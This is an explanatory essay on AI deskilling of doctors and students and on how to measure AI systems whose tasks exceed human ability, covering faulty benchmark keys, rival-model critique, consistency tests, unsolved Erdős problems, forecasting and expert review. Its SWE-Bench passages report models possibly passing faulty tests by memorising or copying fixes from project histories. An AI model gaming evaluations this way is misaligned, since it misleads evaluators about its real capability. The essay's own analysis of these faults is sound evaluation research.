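People who already have a skill may lose it once a system does part of the work. Researchers have looked for this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. If doctors stop searching carefully because they expect a mark, they will miss more of what the software misses.

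*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that found signs of this loss. In the three months before their clinics introduced the software, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software. The study was not randomised, so differences between the two groups of patients, or the season, may have affected the results.

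A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. It covered 5,013 examinations from before they had the software, while they used it and after they lost access to it.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
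|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. Their overall detection rate was still higher afterwards, but mainly because the three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did few examinations in the last phase. Adjusting for which doctor did each examination removed almost all of this remaining improvement. The software therefore helped these doctors without teaching them much. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

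The trial doesn't rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, slightly less than the fall of six in the Polish study. The software also didn't help these doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. Extra practice during the trial could have hidden some loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. Three of them also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, too few to show whether their performance had changed.

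### Does relying on AI weaken checking?

In a study of university mathematics, Osano argues that overseeing AI is the skill students are least likely to build by studying with it. Osano distinguishes two kinds of check that a student might have to make. A student can do a *bounded* check, such as putting a claimed solution back into an equation, without being able to find the solution. *Unbounded* checks, such as deciding whether a step in a proof is valid or whether an equation is a good model of the situation, take about as much ability as doing the work.

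Suppose a pond holds 100 fish, then 120 a year later and 144 the year after that. An AI system offers the formula 100 × 1.2ᵗ for the number after t years. A student can easily confirm that it gives all three figures. But it also gives more than 3,800 fish after 20 years, and the pond may not have enough food for them. A curve that levels off could fit the first three figures almost as well. To choose between the two, the student has to know something about how populations grow, which they can't learn by plugging numbers into the formula.

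According to Osano, students normally develop this sort of judgement by working through problems themselves. If an AI system does that work for them too early, they may never learn to check its work. They may also fail to notice this gap, since people are poor judges of how well they have understood technical material. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industry in 1983. Automation leaves operators to monitor the machines and take over when the machines fail, but gives them less practice at the skills this requires.

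Osano argues that AI systems differ from calculators, in response to the objection that people raised the same concern about calculators and students' grasp of numbers did not collapse. Osano says that students usually learned arithmetic first, and that they still had to learn to build models and write proofs because a calculator could do neither. An AI system can attempt all of these tasks, and its mistakes can look as convincing as its correct answers.

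The argument is plausible, but the experiments support only part of it. The school exam measured how well students solved problems, not whether they could find mistakes in an AI system's solutions. A student who gets worse at solving need not get equally worse at checking. Students might become good checkers in another way, such as by practising on solutions with planted mistakes. Osano leaves open whether people have to do the work themselves first or whether this is only how teachers have usually taught mathematics. A direct test would have students learn a topic with or without AI, then count how many mistakes each group finds in AI-written proofs.

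Osano recommends that students learn to do a kind of work before they delegate it, and delegate only what they can check. Students who follow this advice can still use a solver far stronger than themselves when a bounded check exists. The advice is much more restrictive for open-ended work, because a student who can check the result could probably have produced it.

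## How can a system be measured when nobody can solve its tasks?

Researchers usually measure AI systems with *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. A benchmark resembles a school exam, in which a teacher writes the questions, works out the answers and marks each attempt. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe four things that can go wrong once the systems are better than the people who set the exam:

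- Nobody can write hard enough questions, so all the best systems get nearly full marks and the scores no longer separate them.
- Nobody can confirm the official answers, so a system may lose marks for being right.
- Nobody can mark a complete attempt, such as a 50-page proof.
- Nobody can tell how hard a question is. If every system fails it, the question may be difficult, ambiguous or impossible.

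An exam can still work despite some of these losses. For example, a program can do the marking if each answer is a single number. But every score then depends on whether the person who worked out the answer key got it right.

### Mistakes in the answer key

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of several hundred original problems written by mathematicians. The hardest would take a specialist days, and a program marks each model's answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. The final figure, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), was 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12.

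If each of these errors had made the program reject right answers, a perfect solver would have scored only 58%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections but the models' ranking stayed broadly similar. We would expect this if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score by about the same amount. A benchmark with many wrong answers can therefore still rank systems, even though it badly understates what they can do.

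Coding benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI audited two of them, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which take tasks from real software projects and run hidden tests on each model's code.

| Benchmark | Who judged the tasks | Tasks covered | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | All 350 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineers | 138 of 500 | 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | AI agents and a researcher | All 731 public tasks | 27.4% |
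| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineers | All 731 public tasks | 34.1% |

For SWE-bench Verified, the engineers checked only the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). They found 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set, even though three experts had checked every task in 2024 to remove this kind of fault. For SWE-Bench Pro, both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed faults in the rest.

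Many of the tests were too strict. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so correct code with a different name failed.

A model can pass such a test if its training data included the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a setting from a later version of the software, which the tests required but the task description didn't specify. Success on a faulty task may therefore reflect memory rather than skill.

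OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks were faulty, only 65.9% were sound, so at least 14 percentage points of the 80.3% came from faulty tasks.

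Some of the faulty tests accept incomplete fixes. Some models may also have cheated by copying fixes from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This range is lower than OpenAI's estimates, perhaps because it leaves out tests that are too lenient.

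Lenient tests are harder to find than strict ones. OpenAI chose SWE-bench Verified tasks to audit by looking at failures, but a lenient test lets a wrong program pass, so there is no failure to investigate. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers labeled lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%.

### Letting rival models look for mistakes

A reviewer can often confirm a specific mistake in an answer key without being able to write the key. Marro and colleagues based *critique-resilient benchmarking* on this kind of check, so it has no answer key. An answer stands unless a rival model gives evidence of an error, such as a counterexample, and a judge with limited time accepts that evidence.

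The models write the questions for one another, and each contest has four steps:

1. One model, the questioner, writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for faults in both. If the judges uphold a single objection, the question is out.
2. Another model, the answerer, tries the question and loses if it gives up.
3. The questioner either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or names a specific fault. The fault can be a mistake or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
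4. The two models can argue for up to five turns each. The remaining models then vote, and a person decides if they disagree.

Since the questioner's own answer has to survive, a model can't win by asking impossible questions.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5, the oldest, to much stronger ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions, and the other seven models tried to answer each one, for a total of 2,464 answers. Only 271 questions passed the first step, which left 1,897 answers to score. The four strongest models produced a valid question in every area. GPT-3.5 produced only eight, even with up to five attempts per area.

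The people who settled disputes had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They spent about 90 hours on 186 disputes, including those from preliminary runs, or roughly half an hour per dispute. They could use any tool, including language models.

Nobody had to say in advance how hard a question was. The researchers estimated this from the results, using the formula

P(answerer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d)),

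where s is the answerer's strength and d is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the answerer has a 50% chance of winning, and if s is larger by 2, it has an 88% chance. The researchers chose the values of s and d that best explained all the results together. A question that defeats strong models gets a high d, so a model that answers it gains more than it would from an easy one.

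### Do the rankings mean anything?

The estimates correctly predicted 92.2% of the results on questions left out of the calculation. Always predicting a win for the answerer would have been right 64.6% of the time. The ranking of answerers also resembled the models' rankings on three mathematics competitions, with average correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the eight models form two groups that are very far apart. Four scored above 80% on every competition, and the other four scored below 30%. A method that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76.

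The experiment also didn't use tasks beyond human ability. The sample questions in the paper, such as finding the singular points of a curve, resemble exercises from graduate courses. When Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the answers, it marked 97–99% of the four strongest models' answers as correct, so the questions were too easy to show which of these models was best.

Marro and colleagues also tested whether a weak model could settle the disputes instead of people. With GPT-3.5 as the adjudicator, the ranking of the answerers stayed the same. With five of the other models, two adjacent answerers swapped places. But people had settled only 44 disputes about answers, which is 2% of the 1,897 results, so an adjudicator that tossed a coin each time would have changed about 1% of the results. The test shows that the rankings didn't depend much on the adjudicator, but it is weak evidence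 that GPT-3.5 judges well, and even weaker evidence that a person would.

In one dispute, an answerer admitted calling a quantity by the wrong name. GPT-3.5 wrote that the critic was right but ruled for the answerer. The other judges all ruled for the critic. Because the vote wasn't unanimous, a person had to settle the dispute, even though the two sides already agreed.

### Surviving criticism is not the same as being right

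In 1,201 of the 1,897 contests, the questioner accepted the answer. No other model looked for a mistake, so the result depended on one critic, which was sometimes much weaker than the answerer. Even when a critic objects, the judges may all make the same error, and then the dispute never reaches a person. Under the rules, the answerer also wins if the critic names the wrong mistake, even if the judges detect that the answer is wrong.

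A right answer can lose as well, if it leaves out steps that the judge would need. The scores therefore partly measure legibility.

To measure how reliable the critics were, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4's judgments in place of ground truth. GPT-5.4 judged that GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's critiques. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But GPT-5.4 may be wrong, and it may make the same mistakes as the models it judges.

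The 95% figure also seems to exclude the errors that GPT-3.5 missed. The relation between the paper's two scores for each critic suggests that the researchers counted only critiques that claimed to find an error. If so, a critic that made one correct objection and missed fifty other errors would score 100%.

Some wrong answers have no small mistake that a critic can point to. If a ten-year economic plan is likely to fail because its parts work badly together, a critic can't prove this by quoting one sentence. Marro and colleagues accept that their method suits only fields in which wrong answers usually contain a mistake that a judge can check separately. The theory of debate shows that even in mathematics, a critic may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step.

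### Looking for contradictions

Marro and colleagues also paired surviving answers to the same question and had GPT-5.4 decide whether both could be right. Among the four strongest models, at most 0.4% of pairs contradicted each other. Between GPT-3.5 and these four models, 9 of 62 pairs did. If the stronger models were right in those 9 cases, about one in seven of GPT-3.5's surviving answers was wrong.

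A *consistency test* looks for answers that can't all be true. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used such tests on tasks where the right answer is unknown or disputed. They found that a superhuman chess program sometimes gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, although a record can only stand or improve. An AI model acting as a judge granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

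If a system's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. But answers can be consistent without being correct. For example, a program that rated every chess position as even would give equivalent positions the same rating, but many of those ratings would be wrong. Training a system to pass consistency tests could also teach it to repeat its mistakes more reliably.

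### Setting problems that nobody has solved

Systems can also be tested without an answer key on unsolved problems whose solutions a machine can check. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, many of them still open. AI companies often announce solutions to them, but these announcements are a poor way to compare systems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that companies don't report their failures and often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped.

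A problem listed as open may already have been solved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Those solutions were missing from the website that listed the problems as open.

Thomas Bloom, who runs that website, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean without human help, within 72 hours and a $300 budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

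Astra also disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1931, but this cost $405, so it didn't count. The conjecture concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two groups have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős thought the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, although the proof doesn't show how large n has to be.

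A pass on this benchmark is stronger evidence than a pass on any of the others. If the Lean statement faithfully states the problem, a pass means the theorem is true, and the model can't have memorised the proof because none existed when it was trained. But a failure is hard to interpret. In additional attempts, Astra solved two more problems, each in only one of three tries, so a single failed attempt doesn't show that a problem is beyond a model. The four models that scored zero may also differ widely in ability.

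A model may also find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library.

The benchmark also shrinks as its problems are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release that month. Later models could train on these solutions and repeat them, so Epoch can compare those models fairly only on the remaining problems.

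Other benchmarks ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a graph with a certain property. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems can't take this form, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. When a problem does take this form, the object may not exist, which makes the task impossible. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the problems in its own benchmark of this kind, FrontierMath: Open Problems, are impossible for this reason, so even a perfect system might score only 60%.

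The programs that test the objects can also be wrong. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs might not have recognised correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a mathematician has to confirm a solution before it counts towards the main score.

### Waiting to see what happens

People can check a system's forecast against what happens, even if nobody understands how the system made it. This works for weather, elections, prices and the results of experiments. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training.

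Many forecasts are probabilities, and a common way to score them is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster does best on average by giving its honest estimate.

A good record over many forecasts is strong evidence of skill at similar questions, but a good short record may be luck. Someone who tossed a coin for ten yes-or-no questions would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. Among 100 systems that only guessed, we would expect about five to do this well.

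Events also settle only some of the questions people care about. If a system says that a new tax would cause a recession and the government decides against the tax, nobody finds out whether the system was right. A forecast about 2050 won't help anyone decide whether to trust the system now. And even a correct forecast doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound, because it could have been right by luck.

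### Asking experts to review the work

Research papers rarely have a single answer that a program or an event could confirm, so researchers also ask experts to review AI systems' work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that uses problems from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had solved each problem but had not published the proof. In the second round, the organisers gave ten problems to four AI systems, and at least one system received a passing grade on seven of them.

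Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who had written them. They could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof, and they judged its originality, clarity and the accuracy of its citations, which Lean can't do. But such verdicts are partly opinion, and the organisers have to recruit referees again for every new system.

Expert review is particularly useful for open-ended research, where choosing a good question or experiment matters as much as carrying out the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A test that only checked whether the code ran could have missed what they objected to.

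The original authors knew the questions unusually well, which should have helped them notice weaknesses, but they may also have preferred their own approach. A review by experts who had not worked on the questions would help rule out this bias. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and the method depends on finding experts who can follow the work. Even if those experts reviewed the work favourably, they could have missed a mistake that was too subtle for them.
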